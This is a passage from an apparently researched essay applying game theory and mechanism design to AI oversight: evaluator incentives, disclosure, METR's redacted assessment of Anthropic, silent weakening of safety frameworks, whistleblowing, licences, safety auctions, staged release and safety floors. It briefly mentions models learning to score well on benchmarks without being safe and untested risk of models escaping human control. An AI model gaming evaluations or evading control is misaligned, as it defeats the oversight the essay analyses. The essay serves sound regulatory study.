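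The Gujarat scheme resembles vigilant pay more than a bounty. Auditors were paid regardless of what they found and lost some of the money only if their readings were wrong. A bounty would have encouraged them to exaggerate the pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an article from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports that the state's regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require checks on the auditors' work.

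### From factories to AI developers

AI developers' arrangements with outside evaluators resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Hadfield and Clark describe developers moving from purely internal tests to outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. In 2023, Anthropic hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers still mostly choose whom to invite, so even an evaluator that charges nothing has a conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes its conclusions can refuse to invite it back.

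The central fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A government could charge each developer a fee and use the money to pay evaluators at a fixed rate. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. If only three organisations could do the work, a developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them.

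Checking the evaluators' work would be harder still. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same pollutant again at the same chimney with the same equipment, usually within two weeks. Evaluators of AI models have no such standard procedure, and two careful teams can reach different conclusions. Suppose a second evaluation exposes a poor auditor with probability q but wrongly flags a good one with probability f. The payment has to exceed $1/(q-f)$. If q is 0.8, the payment has to exceed 1.25 when there are no false alarms and 2 when f is 0.3. If a second evaluation flags good auditors as often as poor ones, no payment is large enough. Better evaluation methods would therefore reduce the payment needed to motivate auditors, as well as making their audits more useful.

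None of these changes would give an evaluator access to anything the developer wanted to hide. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. An AI developer can do more to prepare, such as giving the evaluator a different version of the model from the one it later releases, or too little time for difficult tests. Legal powers would help, but they might not be enough. Gujarat could close a factory that submitted no audit and cut off its water and electricity, yet about 30% of the factories in the experiment did not submit one in a given year.

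## What developers disclose and what insiders report

An auditor depends on the developer for most of its evidence. The developer knows which tests it ran on a model and what they showed. A regulator can learn this from what the developer chooses to publish, from a test whose result the developer can't hide, or from an employee who reports it.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose a developer has a safety score between 0 and 100 for its model, with every score equally likely. The developer can prove the score at no cost or stay silent, but it can't fake one. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect.

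If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect a score of 50, so any developer with a higher score would gain by publishing it. Silence would then imply a score below 50, or 25 on average, so developers between 25 and 50 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats at 25, 12.5 and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. In general, if developers below some score t stay silent, customers expect a silent developer to score t/2. A developer at exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so t = t/2, which means t = 0.

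Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. If it worked perfectly, nobody would need disclosure laws. One obstacle is that publishing can hurt a developer, through the expense of writing a report or the harm from showing rivals how a model works. If publishing reduces a developer's payoff by c, the condition becomes t − c = t/2, so developers with scores below 2c stay silent. When c is 10, those with scores below 20 stay silent, and when c is 50, nobody publishes.

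Ronald Dye identified another obstacle in 1985: outsiders may not know whether the firm has any information to disclose. Suppose a developer has tested its model with probability q, and a developer that hasn't tested can't prove it. A silent developer may then be hiding a bad score or may have no score at all. Developers that have tested stay silent below

$$t = 100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

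If 75% of developers have tested, those who scored below 33 stay silent. Even if 99% have tested, those who scored below 9 stay silent. A rule requiring developers to say which tests they had run, but not the results, would make silence about the results suspicious again and restore the pressure to disclose them.

Unravelling also requires evidence that outsiders can verify. If any developer can claim a score of 100, the claim is worthless. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks AI safety is close to this situation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good benchmark result may only mean that the model learned to do well on the benchmark.

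### What METR could publish about Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and commercial secrecy was the main obstacle. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which makes Anthropic's reason plausible.

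Disclosing evidence to an outside evaluator harms a developer less than publishing it, because rivals don't see the details. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That deals with Dye's problem, because readers know that the evidence exists. But they can't assume that a redaction hides bad news, because Anthropic would want to hide a useful technical measurement whether or not the result was favorable.

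Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and the redactions limit how far they can check it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate from benchmarks alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Under the unravelling argument, readers would assume the worst about that division, but in practice a company can drop a check for more ordinary reasons, such as the staff time it takes.

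A developer can also disclose something true but vague. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called an overall figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

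The figure mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Unravelling suggests that readers of such statements should assume the least favourable value the words allow. A reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.99 would have been very close to METR's figure.

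### Promises that change quietly

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document describing how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied whether readers can tell when these promises change. Zhu collected the public versions from twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. For eight pairs, the developer had published some account of what it had changed.

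Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, such as changes to a commitment's scope, strength or consequences. In 252 cases (64%), a reader could not learn from the developer's account that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. A more lenient count, which excludes cases where the account mentioned the right kind of commitment, gives 118 (30%).

Across the twelve pairs, developers made 306 changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The new version replaced the number and dates with a reference to "historical rates", while the announcement described DeepMind's capability levels as "sharpened".

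Developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced on the strict count, compared with 52% of strengthenings. That looks like the selective silence in Dye's model, but the effect is modest. Zhu's counts imply that 82% of the unannounced changes to existing commitments and 69% of the announced ones were weakenings. Developers announced many weakenings, so a reader who discovers an unannounced change should be only a little more suspicious than usual. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write up the changes may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

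The counts are somewhat uncertain. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. The finding that most changes are weakenings held up better.

Developers can stay silent about changes to a framework even though anyone can download both versions, because few people will compare two long documents line by line. Someone who reads only the developer's summary can't tell an unmentioned change from no change. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy either requirement by describing general themes. Zhu proposes requiring a list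 of every material change and its direction. This would burden developers very little, and the EU's AI Office, which already receives each update within five business days, could check the list.

### When the developer designs the test

A regulator might prefer a test whose result the developer must publish. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 how much the choice of test can matter even when nobody lies. They called the problem Bayesian persuasion.

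Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 30% chance of being safe and will approve it if that chance is at least 50%. Without a test, it refuses. A perfect test would win approval 30% of the time. The developer can do better by designing an easier test, one that every safe model passes and that 3/7 of unsafe models (about 43%) pass too. The chance of a pass is then

$$0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7}=0.6,$$

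and half of the models that pass are safe, which is just enough for the regulator. The developer wins approval 60% of the time, although the regulator knows exactly how the test works and sees the true result.

No test can do better than this. If the regulator approves with probability A, and at least half of approved models are safe, then the chance that a model is both approved and safe is at least A/2. This chance can't exceed 30%, so A can't exceed 60%.

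If approving a safe model is worth +1 to the regulator, approving an unsafe one −1 and refusing a model 0, the developer's test gives the regulator 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 on average, the same as refusing every model untested. A perfect test would give it 0.3. A developer that already has the regulator's confidence has even less reason to test well. If the regulator initially thought the model was 60% likely to be safe, instead of 30%, the developer would do best to offer no test, because approval would be certain without one.

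An imperfect independent evaluator can still improve on this. If its test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, the regulator approves 34% of the time and gets 0.2. But the evaluator has to be competent. If its test passed 60% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, only 46% of the passing models would be safe, so the regulator would refuse them all and again get 0.

The regulator could instead let the developer design the test but commit to a stricter standard. If it approves only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the developer's best test leads to approval a third of the time and gives the regulator a payoff of about 0.27. This is more than the 0.2 it gets with the independent evaluator, because the developer in this example can tell safe models from unsafe ones more accurately. But the regulator has to reject a model that turns out to be 80% likely to be safe,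 even though approving it looks sensible. It also has to understand the developer's test well enough to know how many unsafe models would pass.

The developer's advantage disappears if it can repeat the test secretly. With three attempts, an unsafe model would pass the developer's original test at least once 81% of the time. Only about 35% of models with a passing result would then be safe, and a regulator that suspected secret retesting would refuse them. Registering each test in advance would therefore help the developer as well.

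Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In the later assessment, METR chose its own methods, which is closer to independent testing. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

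### Rewards, retaliation and false reports

Employees often know which tests a developer ran and which results it withheld. Katyal (2019) argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that protecting whistleblowers can counterbalance the trade secrecy that keeps outsiders from examining algorithms.

Insider reports can lead more developers to withhold their scores, even as fewer succeed in hiding them. In Dye's example, 75% of developers have tested. If an insider exposes 40% of hidden scores, observers have more reason to believe that a developer that stays silent and isn't exposed never tested. More tested developers therefore stay silent, and the threshold for disclosure rises from 33 to 37. But the share of tested developers that successfully hide their scores falls from 33% to 22%. A penalty for concealment would reduce it further.

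Whether an employee reports depends on what they expect to happen next. Let a be the chance that the regulator acts on a report, R the reward if it does, s the value the employee places on stopping the wrongdoing, c the relief of having spoken up, and L the expected loss from retaliation. The employee reports if

$$a(R+s)+c>L.$$

Suppose retaliation would cost an employee $3 million in pay and shares and has a 60% chance of happening, so L is $1.8 million. If the regulator acts on half of all reports, an employee who cares only about money needs a reward of more than $3.6 million. At 30% of the fine, the top rate that the American financial regulators pay, the fine would have to exceed $12 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, but even 10% of a $600 million European fine would be more than enough. Anonymity can be as effective as a larger reward. If it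 cut the chance of retaliation to 10%, the reward would only have to exceed $0.6 million.

Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur published an economic model of whistleblowing in 2009. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) notes that, in their model, the best policy depends on whistleblowers' motives. The formula suggests why. An employee who mainly wants to stop the harm (a large s) will stay quiet if the regulator seldom acts. One who wants a clear conscience (a large c) will report anyway, so the regulator can decline to act on some minor reports without discouraging others. A heavy penalty on the employer may lead someone with a grudge to report on weak evidence.

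Rewards can also attract false reports. Beri and Baker, drawing on work by Yehonatan Givati, argue that the effect on deterrence depends on how often false reports succeed. Fines on innocent firms weaken the incentive to obey, as false alarms in an inspection do. Suppose a reward raises the chance of a report from 40% to 60% for a guilty firm, and from 10% to 50% for an innocent one. If the regulator upholds 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, breaking the rules raises the chance of a fine by 35 percentage points without the reward and 49 with it. If the regulator upholds 90% of both, the increase is 27 points without the reward and only 9 with it, so the reward weakens deterrence. The reward should also be smaller than the fine. Otherwise, a firm and an employee could arrange a violation and split what is left of the reward after paying the fine.

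### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied what happened to real whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They recorded up to 58 details of each case from interviews, press reports and academic work, and gave a range where information was missing.

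At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Half first raised their concerns with someone inside it, but at least 83% eventually reported them outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, including 20–30% who were unjustly dismissed, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped the careers of a few.

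At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others. A third or more had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. These figures don't show that money is unimportant, because only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. However, Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could gain financially, and their main motives were still integrity, justice and altruism.

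The sample includes only people who spoke up and were heard, so it can't show what would have persuaded the colleagues who kept quiet. Famous cases probably understate how often people who report seek anonymity (only 13% did here) and may overstate how often they face retaliation, since it is easier to punish somebody whose name is known. The evidence that rewards increase reporting comes from other research, mainly experiments.

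Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, perhaps more than 30%, and letting them report anonymously. They also want an office with enough staff to read the reports. The American securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small to sort through the tips. Delays caused by understaffing can make even a generous reward too small to persuade an employee to report. If the anonymous employee in the example thought the regulator had only a 5% chance of acting, the necessary reward would rise from $0.6 million to $6 million.

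## Licences, auctions and staged approval

A regulator that can't see how safe a model is or rely on the developer's account of it can still write rules under which safe and unsafe developers behave differently. Game theorists call this mechanism design. They usually start with a game and predict how people will play it, but here they start with the result they want and look for a game that produces it.

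### Rules that sort developers

Suppose a developer knows whether its model is safe and the regulator doesn't. The regulator has a test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time. It offers two licences. The restricted licence is free, covers only low-risk uses and is worth 20 to any developer. The full licence is worth 100, but the developer has to pay a non-refundable fee of 50 before the test, and gets no licence if the model fails. Applying for the full licence therefore gives a developer an average payoff of 40 if its model is safe and −20 if it is unsafe, compared with 20 from the restricted licence in either case.

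| | Restricted licence | Full licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 20 | 0.3 × 100 − 50 = −20 |

Each developer does best by choosing the licence the regulator intended for it, so the rules are incentive-compatible. They also satisfy the participation constraint, meaning each developer gets at least as much as it would by staying out (0 in this case).

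Any fee between 10 and 70 would separate safe developers from unsafe ones. Below 10, an unsafe developer would gamble on passing the test, and above 70 a safe one would settle for the restricted licence. The range shrinks as unsafe models become more likely to pass. If they passed 80% of the time, only fees between 60 and 70 would work, and if they passed as often as safe models, no fee would. Because developers pay in advance, the scheme doesn't depend on collecting money after an accident, but it excludes a safe startup that can't raise 50.

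### An auction for safety

A minimum safety standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose making developers compete on safety. They revised the paper in 2026 under the title *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*.

The regulator first sets a minimum safety score and announces a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. By law, every developer that wants to release a model has to submit it. The regulator scores the models, rejects those below the minimum and clears the rest for release. It then pairs the cleared models at random, and the developer of the higher-scoring model in each pair gets the bonus. This is an all-pay auction because each developer's bid is the amount it spends on safety, and the losers don't get their money back.

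Without the bonus, developers would spend just enough to reach the minimum. With it, let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value of the bonus to a particular developer, and F(z) the share of developers who value the bonus at less than z. In equilibrium, the developer spends

$$p+vF(v)-\int_0^v F(z)\,dz.$$

Suppose meeting the minimum costs 50, every developer finds release worth more than that, and the values they put on the bonus are spread evenly between 0 and 20. A developer that values the bonus at v then spends 50 + v²/40. One that values it at 10 spends 52.5, so it pays an extra 2.5 for an even chance of winning, and one that values it at 20 spends 60. On average, developers spend 53.3, which is 3.3 above the minimum, and win bonuses worth 6.7 to them. This is a good bargain for the regulator only if the bonus is cheap to provide.

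Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises participation by up to 15% and spending on safety by up to 20%. They calculated these figures from assumed values, not from observations of developers. They compare the auction with a rule that sets a minimum score and offers no bonus, so part of the gain comes simply from offering developers more. A flat subsidy for every cleared model would also attract more developers, but it wouldn't lead any of them to exceed the minimum.

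The gain in spending is also smaller when standards are stricter. If developers' total values are spread evenly up to some maximum, the paper's formulas imply that average spending rises by 19% when meeting the minimum standard costs a quarter of that maximum, 12% when it costs half and 10% when it costs three quarters.

Random pairing can be unfair, because the two safest models may be paired with each other and one of them wins nothing. One alternative in the paper is to share out the bonus by rank, so that the median developer gets half of it.

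A more serious difficulty is that Bornstein and colleagues assume safety can be measured on one scale and that a higher score costs more. To check the link between score and cost, they trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced sets of faces. As the minority group's share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Nobody has a comparably simple scale for whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and the paper leaves the evaluation procedure to future work. If training a model to do well on the test is cheaper than making it safe, the auction rewards test performance instead of safety, and a bigger bonus makes the problem worse.

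### Betting on compliance

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) replace the pass mark with a bet. A developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence specifies how much the developer may earn for each possible set of test results, up to a cap.

For example, suppose a model complies if it responds safely to more than 90% of test questions, and the developer pays a fee of 15, which becomes its stake. Under one licence, each safe response multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each unsafe one multiplies it by 0.55. A model that is safe exactly 90% of the time neither gains nor loses on average, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. After 50 questions, a model that is safe 98% of the time turns the 15 into 107 on average, while one that is safe 85% of the time turns it into 4. The developer of the 85% model expects to lose about 11, so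 it stays out. Other licences on the menu involve larger or smaller bets, but the developer of a non-compliant model can't expect a profit from any of them.

Singh and colleagues then ask which safety rules a regulator can enforce in this way, keeping out every violator without driving away any compliant developer. They prove that a rule can be enforced this way if and only if it also prohibits every random mixture of violating models and any borderline case that violating models can approach arbitrarily closely. Mathematically, the probability distributions of violators' test results must form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set.

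If a service sends each question at random to one of two models, its expected earnings under any licence are an average of what the two models would earn separately. This mixture can't expect to recover the fee unless at least one of the models can, so the regulator can't attract the mixture without also attracting at least one of the models.

Many ordinary rules fail this condition. Suppose a model may make errors on at most 10% of medical questions and at most 10% of legal ones. Model A has error rates of 2% and 14%, and model B has 14% and 2%, so both break the rule. A service that uses each model half the time has an error rate of 8% on both subjects, so it complies. Singh and colleagues treat this as a loophole because the developer has improved neither model. But the service's users face fewer errors in their worse subject than users of either model alone. Either way, the regulator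 has to reject a compliant service or admit a violator. The same problem affects most checklists that require a model to pass every item.

The regulator could ban the mixtures too, though that would exclude some compliant developers. It could instead limit the average error rate, which satisfies the theorem. But an average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which would be unacceptable if one of the areas were help with biological weapons.

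In one simulation, a developer mixed three banned patterns of results in equal parts. It got a profitable licence from a regulator that compared it with each pattern separately, but not from one that also banned mixtures. Another experiment used photographs of birds, in which waterbirds usually appeared in front of water. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model trained not to rely on the background reached the cap, while an ordinary model never recovered its fee. The experiments confirm that the bets separate good models from bad ones, but no real developer had to decide whether to enter.

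A real developer might enter at a loss. The developer of the 85% model expects to lose 11 on its licence, but being in the market may also bring it investors, user data or a lead over a rival. If those are worth more than 11 to it, as they could easily be in a race for a large prize, the expected loss won't keep it out. A developer that wrongly believes its model is 98% safe will also enter.

### A trial before wide release

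The central problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is honest overconfidence. The developer thinks harm to outsiders is less likely than the regulator does, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. The paper recommends a limited trial, after which the regulator approves the system or orders its withdrawal.

Suppose an AI system is worth 10 per user in each of two periods and causes outsiders either no harm or harm of 30 per user. The regulator thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so it expects harm of 15 and a net loss of 5 per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it expects harm of 3 per user.

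If a trial with 1% of users reveals whether the system is harmful, the regulator can allow only the trial in the first period and approve the system for the second if it proves harmless. By the regulator's estimate, this is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 4.95 per potential user. Releasing the system to everyone at once, and withdrawing it later if it proves harmful, is worth 5 − 5 = 0.

A tax on harm after it happens wouldn't produce this result. The developer earns 10 per user and expects to pay only 3 in tax, so it still wants to release the system to everyone immediately. A tax of 15 per user, charged in advance, would prevent that, but the developer would then choose too large a trial. It expects a successful trial to lead to later gains of 9 per user, while the regulator expects 5. If the chance of learning the truth rises with the square root of the number of users, the developer wants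 a trial (9/5)² = 3.24 times as large as the regulator does.

To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A limit on the number of users doesn't require this knowledge, and it works even when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues find a tax that performs equally well, but it is in effect a limit, because it confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the ideal trial size.

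This is the best policy by the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is only 10%, immediate release is worth 16 per user over the two periods and the trial about 9. The case for staged approval therefore depends on regulators being less biased than developers. Guerreiro and colleagues assume this, and it is plausible for harms that the developer doesn't pay for.

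They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a trial of this kind. Anthropic chose to restrict the release, whereas in their game-theoretic model the regulator sets the limit and makes the final decision.

A trial is useful only if it can reveal harm. If a dangerous system causes a disaster for one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of revealing the danger. A regulator that thought the system 50% likely to be dangerous should lower its estimate only to 49.7% after a trial without incident. Trials with carefully chosen users also leave out the people most likely to misuse the system. For a trial to be useful, the regulator must also be able to reverse the release, which is impossible once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. When release is irreversible, the best policy in the paper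 is to permit or forbid it at the start.

The results of the trial are public in this model. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, instead consider a developer that learns privately and a regulator that doesn't know what the developer might learn. They find that the rule with the best worst case combines a flat fee at the start with a hard limit on development. Below the limit, further work carries no extra tax, so if bad news makes the developer want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

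The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As time passes without a disaster, a developer may become just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop if it had the same information. Without a limit, a tax that rises in proportion to development can lead to arbitrarily bad results. A regulator that learns about the technology independently can adjust the limit, so it benefits from having its own experts.

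### When slower adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may have disastrous uses. Some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so it is best to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others gradually.

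In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. If no disaster has happened, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what the technology produces. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises it by 1.8 points.

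In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, which seems odd. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay now sacrifices a smaller share of them. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces.

Firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but very harmful to democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every industry without changing the order. Separate tax rates for each industry, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones, could change it.

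The argument for waiting depends on society learning about the danger at the same speed however few people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if it is reversible. A limited trial is a compromise that allows some learning from use while exposing few people. However, it does not reveal harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, such as damage to elections.

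### Developers who can leave

All of these designs assume that a developer can't do better by avoiding the regulator. In the example with two licences, suppose moving abroad is worth 30 to either developer. The safe developer stays, because its full licence is worth 40, but the unsafe one leaves, because its restricted licence is worth only 20. If the risk leaves with it, the regulator may be satisfied. But if criminals can use its model to attack computers in any country, the regulator has lost control of the developer that most needed supervision.

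A government can make leaving less attractive by requiring a licence for every model sold to its residents, wherever the developer is based. This works best if the market is large, and it doesn't stop people from downloading a free model. The regulator could also make the restricted licence more generous. If that licence were worth 35, both developers would stay and each would still choose the licence intended for it, but the regulator would have to allow the unsafe model in more uses.

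## Which firm in the supply chain to regulate

A safety rule can apply to the developer that trains a model, to the deployers that build products on it, or to both. Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify the harm and the actor best positioned to prevent it. That actor often seems to be the deployer. For example, a company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes knows more about hospitals than the developer does. But a rule for deployers also affects how much safety work the developer does, and two recent models differ on whether such a rule can make products less safe.

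### A safety floor that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (published in PNAS in 2026), study one developer and one deployer. A regulator announces safety floors (minimum safety levels) for one or both firms. The firms agree how to split the revenue, the developer brings the model to a safety level $s_0$, and the deployer raises it to $s_1$. If either firm expects a loss, it drops out and neither earns anything.

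In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and the developer gets a share δ of it. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so the profits are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{developer:}\quad & \delta s_1-s_0^2\\
\text{deployer:}\quad & (1-\delta)s_1-(s_1-s_0)^2
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. The deployer earns the most by adding 0.25 to the product's safety, whatever level the developer has reached, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety is therefore 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

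Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the firms already achieve. If the developer does no safety work, the deployer has to do all of it. That costs the deployer 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in the market with a profit of about 0.005. The developer spends nothing and earns 0.245, which is more than before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

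The floor backfires because it guarantees the developer a product with a safety of 0.49, even if the developer does nothing. Without the floor, a developer that did nothing would get a product at 0.25, because the deployer would add only its usual amount. Any deployer floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 cuts safety the most, by about a quarter. If the developer's share of the revenue were 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire.

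In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know every restaurant must do a final inspection.

A regulator that sets one safety floor for all deployers may set it below the level that some already reach, because a floor that is demanding for one industry can be weak for another. In an example with three deployers, Laufer and colleagues find that a common floor lowers safety both for two of them and in total.

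### Why firms might want two floors

The next table compares several rules, still assuming an equal split. The deployer-only floor of 1 and the developer-only floor of 0.5 follow from the same formulas.

| Floors | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
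| Deployer 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor of 1 for the deployer alone doubles safety, but the developer does only enough work to keep the deployer from quitting and takes all the profit. Adding a floor of 0.5 for the developer keeps final safety at 1 and divides the work equally. Each firm then earns 0.25, more than it earns without regulation.

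The firms could reach these levels voluntarily, but neither can trust the other to do so. Suppose they agree that the developer will reach 0.5 and the deployer will then reach 1. Once the developer has reached 0.5, the deployer earns 0.25 if it continues to 1 as agreed and 0.3125 if it stops at 0.75. The developer expects the deployer to stop early, which would leave the developer with only 0.125, so it goes back to investing 0.25. The agreement fails because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the resulting revenue.

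The two floors work as a commitment device because they legally bind each firm to its promise. Together the firms gain 0.125, so they would pay up to that much for regulation. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for safety rules other than keeping out competitors. However, a private contract could achieve the same result if a court could measure safety well enough to enforce it, so the argument for regulation is strongest where such contracts are impractical.

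### The two theorems

Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects are general in games with these quadratic costs, as long as each firm gets some of the revenue (0 < δ < 1):

- Some floor on the deployer alone, below the unregulated safety level, makes the product less safe.
- For some small ε above zero, a developer floor of $s_0+\varepsilon$ and a deployer floor of $s_1+2\varepsilon$ raise both firms' profits, where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the unregulated levels.

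In the example, setting ε to 0.05 gives floors of 0.3 and 0.6, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.21.

In a revised version, Laufer and colleagues extend the theorems to firms that invest in both performance and safety. Let $c_p$ and $c_s$ be a firm's cost coefficients for performance and safety, and let $r_p$ and $r_s$ be the revenue from a unit of each. A further coefficient, k, measures how much work on one raises the cost of the other. Some deployer floor is certain to backfire if, for both firms,

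$$k<\min\left(\sqrt{c_pc_s},\ \frac{c_pr_s}{r_p},\ \frac{c_sr_p}{r_s}\right).$$

This condition ensures that both firms would do some safety work without regulation, since a floor can't reduce safety work if there is none. For example, if both cost coefficients are 1 and customers pay 1 for a unit of performance but only 0.2 for a unit of safety, k must be below 0.2. The mutual-gains theorem applies the same limit to the absolute value of k, which excludes some cases where safety and performance work make each other much cheaper. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this model.

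The split of revenue affects how much the developer cuts its investment. In one of their proofs, Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the split to maximise their total profit after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before, but the final safety level is still 0.49. In simulations, regulation also backfired under two other standard bargaining rules, so renegotiation doesn't prevent the problem.

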